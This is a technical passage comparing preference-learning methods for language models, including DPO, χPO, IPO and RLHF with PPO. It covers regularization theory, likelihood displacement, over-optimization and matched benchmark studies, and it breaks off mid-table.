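KL averages the logarithm of this ratio. For the rare, worthless response, the ratio is about 14,000 but its logarithm is only 9.5. The chi-squared average for the KL-regularized policy is about 9,500, large enough to rule that policy out at the same β. There is also a statistical reason to use the chi-squared penalty. A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses may be inaccurate on another policy's, and Huang and colleagues prove that this loss of accuracy is at most proportional to the square root of the chi-squared average. The penalty is therefore larger for policies that the data cover less well, a principle called pessimism in offline reinforcement learning.

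Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y) / π_ref(y), χPO uses

z + log z

The first term comes from chi-squared and the second from KL. The derivation needs the KL term to keep every probability above zero. The method also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can make a response more likely by a factor of order 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions equal 21 and almost 500 million.

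With a well-chosen β, χPO's true reward falls short of that of any other policy π′ by at most an amount of order

√( C(π′) / n )

where C(π′) is the chi-squared average for π′. (The full bound also depends on the number of possible policies and grows exponentially with R.) The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, rather than every policy or a whole KL ball. In the example, C is 2 for always giving the acceptable response, so χPO is sure to do nearly that well. Song and colleagues had conjectured that KL-regularized RLHF could not have a guarantee of this kind.

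This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' guarantee for KL-regularized learning. The guarantee requires far more than 10,000 pairs at β = 0.05, where its factor of exp(2/β) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4o, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
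|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The difference is not significant at DPO's usual setting, in the first row. χPO tolerates longer training and a much smaller β better than DPO does. Part of this advantage arises because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, so it is more strongly regularized at the same β. The experiment shows little gain in quality for a developer who tunes β and stops training in time.

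### How much of the advantage belongs to KL

RLHF and DPO share the objective that contains the KL penalty, so the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF would learn more from the same labels. KL is also not the best measure of drift in theory. Huang and colleagues prove strong guarantees for RLHF with a chi-squared penalty and for χPO, so the choice of penalty matters for both RLHF and DPO-style methods.

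RLHF benefits from applying the KL penalty to the policy's own responses, because this limits drift that DPO's loss cannot measure. The HyPO experiments suggest that this adds a few points of win rate in summarization. However, it explains RLHF's lower KL better than it explains RLHF's higher win rates, which seem to depend mostly on having a reward model score the new responses.

Song and colleagues kept the KL penalty but changed which responses it applied to. Huang and colleagues used a different divergence but trained only on stored pairs. Neither tested RLHF with a chi-squared penalty on the policy's own samples. Comparing that with ordinary RLHF, using the same reward model, would show whether KL itself is useful or just the customary way to limit drift.

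## Does the logistic loss make DPO unstable?

DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between a preferred and a rejected response widens, so nothing in the loss limits how far the policy drifts. Critics see this as one reason some DPO runs improve for a while and then collapse. But RLHF fits its reward models with the same loss, and methods related to DPO that use other losses have some of the same problems, so the instability may partly have other causes.

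### How hard each pair pushes the policy

Let the margin m be the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair:

m = β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference probabilities are constants, so the policy's parameters affect m only through the two log π terms. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

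−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−m). This weight is also the probability, under the implicit rewards, that a judge would make the opposite choice. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. At a margin of −2, where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, it is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues credit this weighting with preventing the degenerate output they saw without it.

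A modest margin can correspond to a large change in the policy. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses has grown by a factor of e²⁰, or almost 500 million. This is less extreme than it sounds for long responses, because small changes in each token's probability multiply. Making each of 200 tokens 10.5% more probable raises the probability of the whole response by about the same factor.

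### When one response always wins

Suppose judges choose one response over another in a share p of comparisons. The average loss is then

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

If one response beats another with probability p, the expected logistic loss at margin m has derivative σ(m) − p, so the minimum is at m = log(p / (1 − p)). The best margin is 2 if the response wins 88% of the time, 4.6 at 99%, and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100% there is no finite minimum, because increasing the margin always lowers the loss. A larger β doesn't help, since an infinite margin requires an infinite log-ratio whatever β is.

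Preference data can look unanimous even when people disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour it. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

For an unrestricted policy, the loss has no finite minimum if one group of responses to a prompt has won every comparison against the others. This is always true of a prompt with only one labelled pair. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO has exactly one optimum if judges sometimes choose either response and the sampler can draw every response. Real networks share parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the margins between preferred and rejected responses finite, but a network large enough to memorize its labels can keep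 widening all of them.

Plain gradient descent widens the gap slowly because the weight shrinks as the margin grows. On a single pair, going from a margin of 5 to 10 takes more than 140 times as long as going from 0 to 5. However, developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps to compensate for small gradients, so the gap can grow much faster.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with three responses and one label for each pair. The labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO always gave the top-ranked response, regardless of β.

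### A squared loss with a finite target

IPO, their alternative, replaces the logistic loss with

( log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2β) )²

The IPO loss is zero when the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected responses equals 1/(2β). The margin, which is β times that difference, is then one half, and widening it further raises the loss. If the labels disagree and one response wins a share p of the comparisons, the average loss is lowest at a margin of p − 1/2.

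| Share of comparisons won | Best margin for DPO | Best margin for IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.50 |

With IPO, β limits drift from the reference policy even when one response is always preferred. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, IPO's optimum gives the preferred one a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

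However, IPO maximizes the share of comparisons that the policy's responses would win, minus the KL penalty, whereas RLHF and DPO use the log-odds of winning instead of that share when the Bradley-Terry model holds. IPO therefore responds less to strong preferences than DPO does. In the table, raising the preference from 73% to 99% multiplies DPO's margin by 4.6 but only about doubles IPO's. Lowering β would let IPO favour strong winners more, but it would also magnify weak preferences.

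### Why reward models may suffer less

A reward model has the same flaw, because it also needs an infinite reward gap to exactly fit a preference with probability 1. In the optimal RLHF policy, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is the reference model's ratio times exp(gap/β), so an infinite gap would give the rejected response zero probability at any β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less in practice because developers regularize their reward models, which makes the models underfit and keeps the gaps finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

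Suppose a reward model stops training when its rewards for two responses differ by 3. The optimal policy then changes the ratio of the responses' probabilities by a factor of about 20 at β = 1 and 400 at β = 0.5, so β still controls the drift. A DPO run that stopped at a margin of 3 would change the ratio by the same factors. Both methods use the same loss, and the protection comes from stopping or regularizing the fit. In practice, RLHF lets developers stop fitting the reward early and still train the policy for as long as necessary, while in DPO, stopping the fit also ends policy training.

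Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test this argument, since their simulations compared only IPO and DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues found that explicit and implicit rewards fitted the training data about equally well, which doesn't suggest that explicit reward models underfit much more than implicit ones. But two models can fit the same choices about equally well and still have quite different reward gaps on the pairs that are easy for them.

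### Curvature and a summarization test

The logistic loss becomes almost flat at large margins, and an infinite optimum is the extreme case of this weakness. The loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. At β = 0.1, this difference of less than 0.007 corresponds to a difference of 50 between the policies' log-ratios. The loss can therefore be very close to its minimum while the policy is far from where it should be.

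Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, turn this into an error bound that covers DPO, IPO and several relatives. It limits the KL divergence from a benchmark policy to the learned one, and is of order

√(C·ε / c) + e^R · C·ε / c

Here ε is how far the policy's average loss exceeds the minimum, and C measures how well the data cover the benchmark policy's responses. R is the largest difference in log-ratios that the policy class allows. The curvature, c, measures how quickly the loss rises as the policy moves away from the benchmark. It is constant for squared loss, but for logistic loss it shrinks exponentially as R grows, so a run that keeps widening its log-ratio differences weakens the guarantee through both c and e^R.

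Their experiment used a 770-million-parameter T5 model already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. They trained it with each loss, tried three values of β, and regularly had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The table shows the versions that used the reference policy and lists the curvature per unit of margin at the end of training.

| | Logistic loss (DPO) | Squared loss (IPO) |
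|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average difference in log-ratios | 73 | 4.7 |
| Curvature | 0.00066 | 2.0 |
| Quality | Peaked at 2,000 steps, then collapsed | Peaked at a similar time, then held |

The squared loss performed significantly better overall. Dropping the reference policy made it slightly but consistently worse and did not prevent the collapse under the logistic loss.

The theory predicts this pattern, but with R = 73 the factor e^R is about 5 × 10³¹, so the bound is far too loose to predict the size of the effect. It is also an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that DPO has to fail. The experiment used a different β for each loss, chosen from a short list, and stopping at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. The results are good evidence that squared loss tolerates long training better, but the experiment included no RLHF policy.

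### Why a preferred response can become less likely

During the collapse, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell sharply. They fell less under the squared loss. The DPO loss can keep falling while both responses become rare because it depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. When it happens on a single pair, the cause is that responses share parameters. If every response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step on one pair would always make the preferred response more likely.

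A language model represents the text so far as a vector and takes its dot product with each token's vector to get that token's score. In an invented example, the tokens "No", "Never" and "Yes" have the vectors (−1, 0), (−2, 1) and (1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the text vector changes each token's score by the dot product of that token's vector with (1, −1).

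| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never", up from three times, but the model mostly answers "Yes". "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes most of what they share and leaves a direction that happens to favour "Yes".

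Razin and colleagues prove a general version in which the token vectors also change during training. The preferred token tends to lose more probability when its vector is similar to the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two vectors.

They then trained three models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each response was one token. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

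| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

In the last row, the gain went to another spelling of the same answer, which is harmless. In the other rows, some of the gain went to the opposite answer. Conflicting data and response length can't be the cause, because there was only one prompt and each response was one token long. IPO doesn't use the logistic function and gave similar results, so that function isn't the cause either.

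### Refusals that turned into compliance

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S₊ and S₋ be the sums of the model's text vectors over all the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

A high score means that the rejected response overlaps strongly with the preferred one, so lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred one's. Long rejected responses often have high scores because they add more terms to S₋.

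To test the score, the researchers took groups of 512 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and trained a model on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, though in low-scoring groups they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss.

The most serious harm appeared in safety training. For each unsafe prompt, the researchers sampled two responses from each of two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which the researchers ranked using a reward model. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

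These pairs came from the models themselves, so unfamiliar responses in the data cannot explain the result. Refusal rates rose when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most low-scoring pairs contrasted a refusal with compliance, the distinction the training was supposed to teach. A pair of two refusals gives no information about whether refusing is better than complying. A reward model fitted to such pairs would also have had to extrapolate, but the researchers did not train an RLHF policy for comparison.

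They also note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. Safety training is more vulnerable because the probability displaced from a refusal can shift to a harmful answer.

### When the fall is desirable

Song and colleagues reply that good training can require both probabilities to fall. If the best response is missing from the data, making it more likely lowers the probability of other responses, possibly including both members of a stored pair. In the three-response example from the derivation of DPO, judges prefer B to A, but even the exact optimum makes B slightly less likely because C gains probability.

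*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives another reason to expect the probability of preferred responses to fall. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before starting DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. The average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over such samples is the negative of the forward KL divergence, so any learning lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. In the study's experiments, as these probabilities fell, win rates first rose and then declined.

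Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses gain the probability. Developers can't tell this from the loss or the probabilities of the stored responses, so they have to sample the policy's responses and read them.

### Low ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested whether preference training teaches models to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), they report that most of the models did so for fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The models included some trained with RLHF and some trained with DPO.

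DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, so a policy may never correct a wrong ranking. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response e⁵⁰ times as likely as the preferred one, as can happen when the preferred response is much longer. At β = 0.1, DPO needs a margin above 5 to reverse the order, and by then the gradient's weight on the pair is below 0.007. If judges choose the preferred response only 73% of the time, the optimal margin is about 1, so even perfect training would leave the order wrong. This may be acceptable, since a KL penalty is supposed to preserve some of the reference policy's behavior. But Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect optimization would give and found that real models fell well short of it.

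A different measure, implicit reward accuracy, considers only how the policy has changed from the reference policy, so the reference policy's existing tendencies cancel out. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies this measure and warns that it does not by itself show that output is better, because both responses may become less probable while their ratio improves. In the over-optimization study, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO. Among IPO models, the two rose together only because larger models did better on both.

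### Decline within one pass through the data

The same study trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. It compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 judged the summaries at four intermediate points and at the end of a single pass through the data.

For all three losses, win rates rose with KL at first and then fell. With the weaker penalties, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse while KL kept rising. These runs gained nothing from the remaining three-quarters of the labels, so over-optimization hurts data efficiency as well as stability. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and started to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization.

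The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* notes that RLHF runs also tend to peak and then decline. This usually happens because the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. In the direct methods, the policy's probabilities on unfamiliar responses change only as a side effect of fitting the stored preference pairs.

### Likelihood terms, length corrections and early stopping

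One common remedy adds −α log π(preferred) to the loss, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With β = 0.1, DPO's gradient on the log-probability of the preferred response has a weight of 0.05 at the start but only 0.0007 at a margin of 5. An added term with α = 0.01 keeps its weight throughout, so it matters little early on and dominates later. The loss then rises sharply if the probability of preferred responses collapses. But the term also trains the policy to imitate the stored responses, which would be a disadvantage if better responses exist outside the data.

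In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the added term kept refusal rates from falling, but filtering the data raised them more. A related method, DPOP, penalizes the policy for making a preferred response less likely than it is under the reference policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' 2025 comparison on multiple-choice questions, DPOP beat DPO by more than five points after training on UltraFeedback but by less than two after training on pairs from the test itself, so the benefit depends on the data.

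Length corrections address a narrower problem. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the same change per token produces a larger margin for a longer response. SimPO divides this sum by the number of tokens. If the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response falls by 0.1, the sum falls by 20 but the average falls by only 0.1. Another correction keeps the sum and adds a term for the difference in length. In the over-optimization study's test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this second correction raised length-adjusted win rates, but the model still over-optimized, possibly more than without the correction. Neither correction gives the logistic loss a finite minimum.

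Early stopping is the simplest remedy and would have prevented the collapse in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but it is hard to know when to stop. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) warns that validation loss, the loss on held-out pairs, is unreliable because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of generated responses. Judging new samples at several checkpoints is more reliable, but it requires extra labels or a model that can replace human judges. The paper also notes that DPO with an added likelihood term has the same kind of theoretical guarantee as χPO, a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one good policy.

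Pushing down the probability of a rejected response that is already unlikely can move probability to whatever output was already most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push in such cases. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation. The problem remains open. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls likelihood displacement a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

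### Separating the loss from the fixed dataset

Comparing DPO with SLiC and IPO helps isolate the effect of the logistic function. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two responses in a pair further apart, using the losses as written in the over-optimization study. That study sets IPO's target margin to 1, which is equivalent to rescaling β. Negative numbers mean the loss pulls the responses back together.

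| Margin | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −8 |

SLiC's hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches 1, so unlike DPO's logistic loss, it has a minimum at a finite margin even when preferences are certain. SLiC and DPO still performed similarly, and only IPO did better, which suggests that the lack of a finite minimum is not DPO's main problem. A likely explanation is that training on one pair also changes the margins of others. When a margin grows too large, IPO's squared loss reduces it, the hinge loss doesn't change it, and the logistic loss increases it slightly.

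The squared loss has no such effect on responses outside the data. The study showed this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. The researchers fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence and then trained it on a single preference pair. With each of the three losses, the network moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. A squared loss can fix the gap between the two responses in a pair, but it does not constrain their total probability.

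Training on new responses addresses that problem without changing the loss. In the REBEL experiments on summarization, iterative DPO kept the logistic loss but trained on new samples. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its improvement over ordinary DPO was more than half as large as REBEL's.

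## Results when both methods get the same preference pairs

If RLHF is more data-efficient than DPO, it should produce a better model from the same preference pairs. Researchers tested this in several studies, most from 2024. RLHF with PPO produced better models than DPO in the two best-known comparisons and roughly tied with it in others. On broad sets of benchmarks, the gap was about one point, much smaller than the gap between models trained on good and bad preference data.

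Even with the same preference pairs, the two methods train under different conditions. RLHF uses more compute and often extra unlabelled prompts, but measuring data efficiency by the number of labels leaves out both. Unequal tuning is a more serious problem, because bad settings can make either method look poor.

### Dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue dataset used in the original DPO experiments. They scored the results with a public reward model that they had not used in training, and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

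| Model | Reward score | Wins against preferred responses (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 | 24 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 | 22 |

When GPT-4 compared the two models directly on 100 prompts, it preferred PPO 42 times and DPO 30 times. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO, 45 times to 29, with 26 ties.

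PPO's lead over DPO is clearest when a second reward model scores the outputs, but these scores may overstate the lead. PPO trains the policy to score highly on one reward model, and the second may score some of the same features too highly.

The KL penalty contributed little to this lead. PPO scored 0.705 with no penalty, 0.718 at β = 0.1 and 0.629 at β = 0.2. DPO was less sensitive to β, scoring between 0.597 and 0.611 as it varied from 0.05 to 0.2. The researchers kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation reward, so these scores would not show any later collapse.

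When both methods were trained on only one part of the dataset, which covers just helpfulness, PPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning fell from 0.186 to 0.070, and DPO's fell from 0.083 to 0.012. PPO kept more of its gain with less data, but the smaller dataset was also narrower, so the result does not isolate the effect of having fewer labels.

### Safety

For safety training, Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. In their main comparison, 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's, and PPO's responses were also more helpful.

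However, the two methods used different sets of pairs in that comparison. DPO's result comes from a filtered dataset that kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, while PPO's comes from the full dataset. The appendix gives results for both methods on each version. Helpfulness is measured relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Pairs used | DPO: safe (%) | PPO: safe (%) | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: helpfulness |
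|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8 | 99.5 | −1.62 | 1.69 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 92.6 | 2.46 | 5.88 |
| One safe and one unsafe response only | 95.8 | 94.9 | −2.86 | −8.04 |

On the full dataset, PPO did far better than DPO, even when DPO started after extra fine-tuning on safe responses. Without that step, DPO's safety rate was 55.4%, while PPO's exceeded 99% with or without it.

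On the most heavily filtered data, DPO was slightly safer and much more helpful than PPO. The remaining labels trained the reward model only on safety, and refusing to answer is always safe, so PPO learned to refuse often. The filtering raised DPO's safety by 24 points, which fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that pairs of similar responses can undermine DPO's safety training. The ranking of the two methods therefore depended on which pairs the researchers kept.

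### The PPO settings that mattered

Xu and colleagues attributed earlier poor results for PPO to its implementation and tested three changes one after another. They rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, raised the batch size from 64 to 512, and let the reference policy follow a moving average of the trained policy. After the last change, the KL penalty mainly slows how fast the policy changes, because it no longer measures drift from a fixed starting point.

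The table shows the effect on dialogue and on APPS, a set of programming problems. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3 |
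| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4 |

A PPO setup that works on one task can fail on another. In dialogue, basic PPO was already well ahead of DPO, and the three changes made little difference. In programming, basic PPO halved the model's success rate, but PPO with all three changes raised it above its starting level.

PPO also beat DPO in programming, but the comparison has little to do with preference labels. PPO received a reward of 10 for each program that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, while DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. On APPS, an iterative version of DPO solved 34.2% of introductory problems, fewer than supervised fine-tuning did. On CodeContests, a harder set, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2%, and DPO solved none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

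This result is good evidence that DPO can collapse on some tasks. It doesn't show that RLHF learns more from human preferences, because the comparison used none and PPO didn't need a learned reward model.

### Five datasets with matched labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more closely matched comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, separately on five preference datasets, cutting larger datasets to 60,908 pairs to save computing. DPO and PPO's reward model used the same pairs, and PPO's prompts also came from those pairs, so PPO had no extra unlabelled prompts. In pilot runs, the researchers tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL coefficients and several batch arrangements for PPO.

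The table shows the average score over six benchmark categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8. The last column comes from a separate set of DPO runs on larger versions of three datasets.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO, same pairs | DPO, more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 (500,000 pairs) |
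| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 (158,530 pairs) |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 (180,099 pairs) |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | |

PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference is statistically significant across datasets. However, repeated runs may vary by a similar amount, since the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback averages 62.2 in this comparison and 61.7 in a separate test of batch sizes.

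The last column allows a rough comparison between PPO's lead over DPO and the gain from more labels. On StackExchange, DPO gained 1.1 points from eight times as many pairs, while PPO scored 0.6 points higher than DPO on the same pairs. On HH-RLHF and Nectar, PPO's lead was about a third of what DPO gained from roughly three times as many pairs. All these differences are small enough for noise to affect them, but they suggest that PPO's advantage on those two datasets was smaller than the gain from tripling the labels.

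PPO led DPO by an average of 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety lead came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO may have scored higher because it learned this unwanted preference less thoroughly.

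On AlpacaEval 2, PPO's lead over DPO averaged 3.4 points. GPT-4 judges the responses in this benchmark and also produced UltraFeedback's preference labels. When Ivison and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while mathematics scores fell. A model can therefore score higher on the benchmark by fitting GPT-4's preferences more closely, even if its other abilities get worse.

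The dataset mattered much more than the method. DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored 61.0, higher than PPO on any of the other four datasets. UltraFeedback's labels average separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and this seems to have mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

### Larger reward models and extra prompts

RLHF can use a better reward model or more prompts without changing the preference data for the policy, so Ivison and colleagues tested whether these changes widen its lead over DPO. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the UltraFeedback average from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from grade-school math problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

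Training the reward model on more labels improved its accuracy but not the policy trained with it. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on about 260,000 pairs from six datasets, more than four times as many as before. Its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, lower than the policy trained with the original reward model.

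Extra unlabelled prompts helped only in a narrow case. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from a mathematics benchmark's training set, accuracy on that benchmark reached 62%, up from 46% before preference training. When the researchers mixed more mathematics and coding prompts into general training, the overall average fell slightly. With a Llama 3 model, the same mixture lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9. RLHF has the advantage that it can use unlabelled prompts, but these experiments don't support relying on them to improve general quality.

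PPO's small lead also required much more training time. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on 256 TPU chips after about ten hours of reward-model training, while DPO took nine hours. A version of PPO that generated responses in larger batches took a fifth of the time, but its average of 61.1 was almost the same as DPO's. Training PPO for more than one pass brought no improvement and occasionally made it collapse entirely, whereas the DPO runs made three passes.

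### Comparisons that ended level

*Tulu 3* (2024), which shares several authors with the previous study, repeated the comparison on a later series of open models. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs from one of their DPO runs and gave PPO the same prompts. PPO's average score was similar to DPO's but slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

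The researchers did not tune the two methods equally. They varied PPO's KL coefficient and learning-rate schedule but trained the reward model only once and did not try to improve it. They thought more tuning could well raise PPO's score.

They also tested several methods on UltraFeedback with an early version of their model, which averaged 55.7 before this training. Standard DPO reached 55.2, and the better of two PPO runs reached 55.5. A version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on its settings. With the same β and learning rate, it scored 57.3 after one pass through the data and 53.4 after three. Its settings therefore changed the score by up to 10.5 points, while standard DPO and the better PPO run differed by only 0.3. This weakens the claim that DPO needs almost no tuning.

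*D2PO* (2024) reports mixed results from 50,000 preference pairs. PPO with a fixed reward model did worse than standard DPO in two of four settings. Applying the DPO loss to new responses, with a fixed reward model picking the preferred ones, did better than standard DPO in all four. This suggests that PPO's weaker results had more to do with optimization than with the reward model. The researchers used the DPO loss for the rest of their work because they found it more stable.

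### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons on fixed human labels mostly use summaries of Reddit posts. On this task, Yun and colleagues found a large lead for RLHF, and Swamy and colleagues found a smaller one. For general assistants, most of the evidence still comes from the 2024 studies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, calls the comparison "nuanced" and relies on Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues for its evidence.

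Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, their best dataset, as large a gap as on any other. This result doesn't support the review's conclusion that DPO can match PPO when preference data are good. The review's estimates of an 8% improvement from better data and only 2.5% from PPO are also for different abilities. The 8% is for instruction following and truthfulness, and the 2.5% is for mathematics.

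*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) includes a more recent test on HH-RLHF that uses DPO and a reward-based alternative as baselines for a different method. The table shows how often each model beat the original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties.

| Model and starting point | DPO (%) | Direct reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 46.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen, after further fine-tuning | 82.0 | 73.8 |
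| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 47.1 | 68.4 |
| Gemma, after further fine-tuning | 54.2 | 75.9 |

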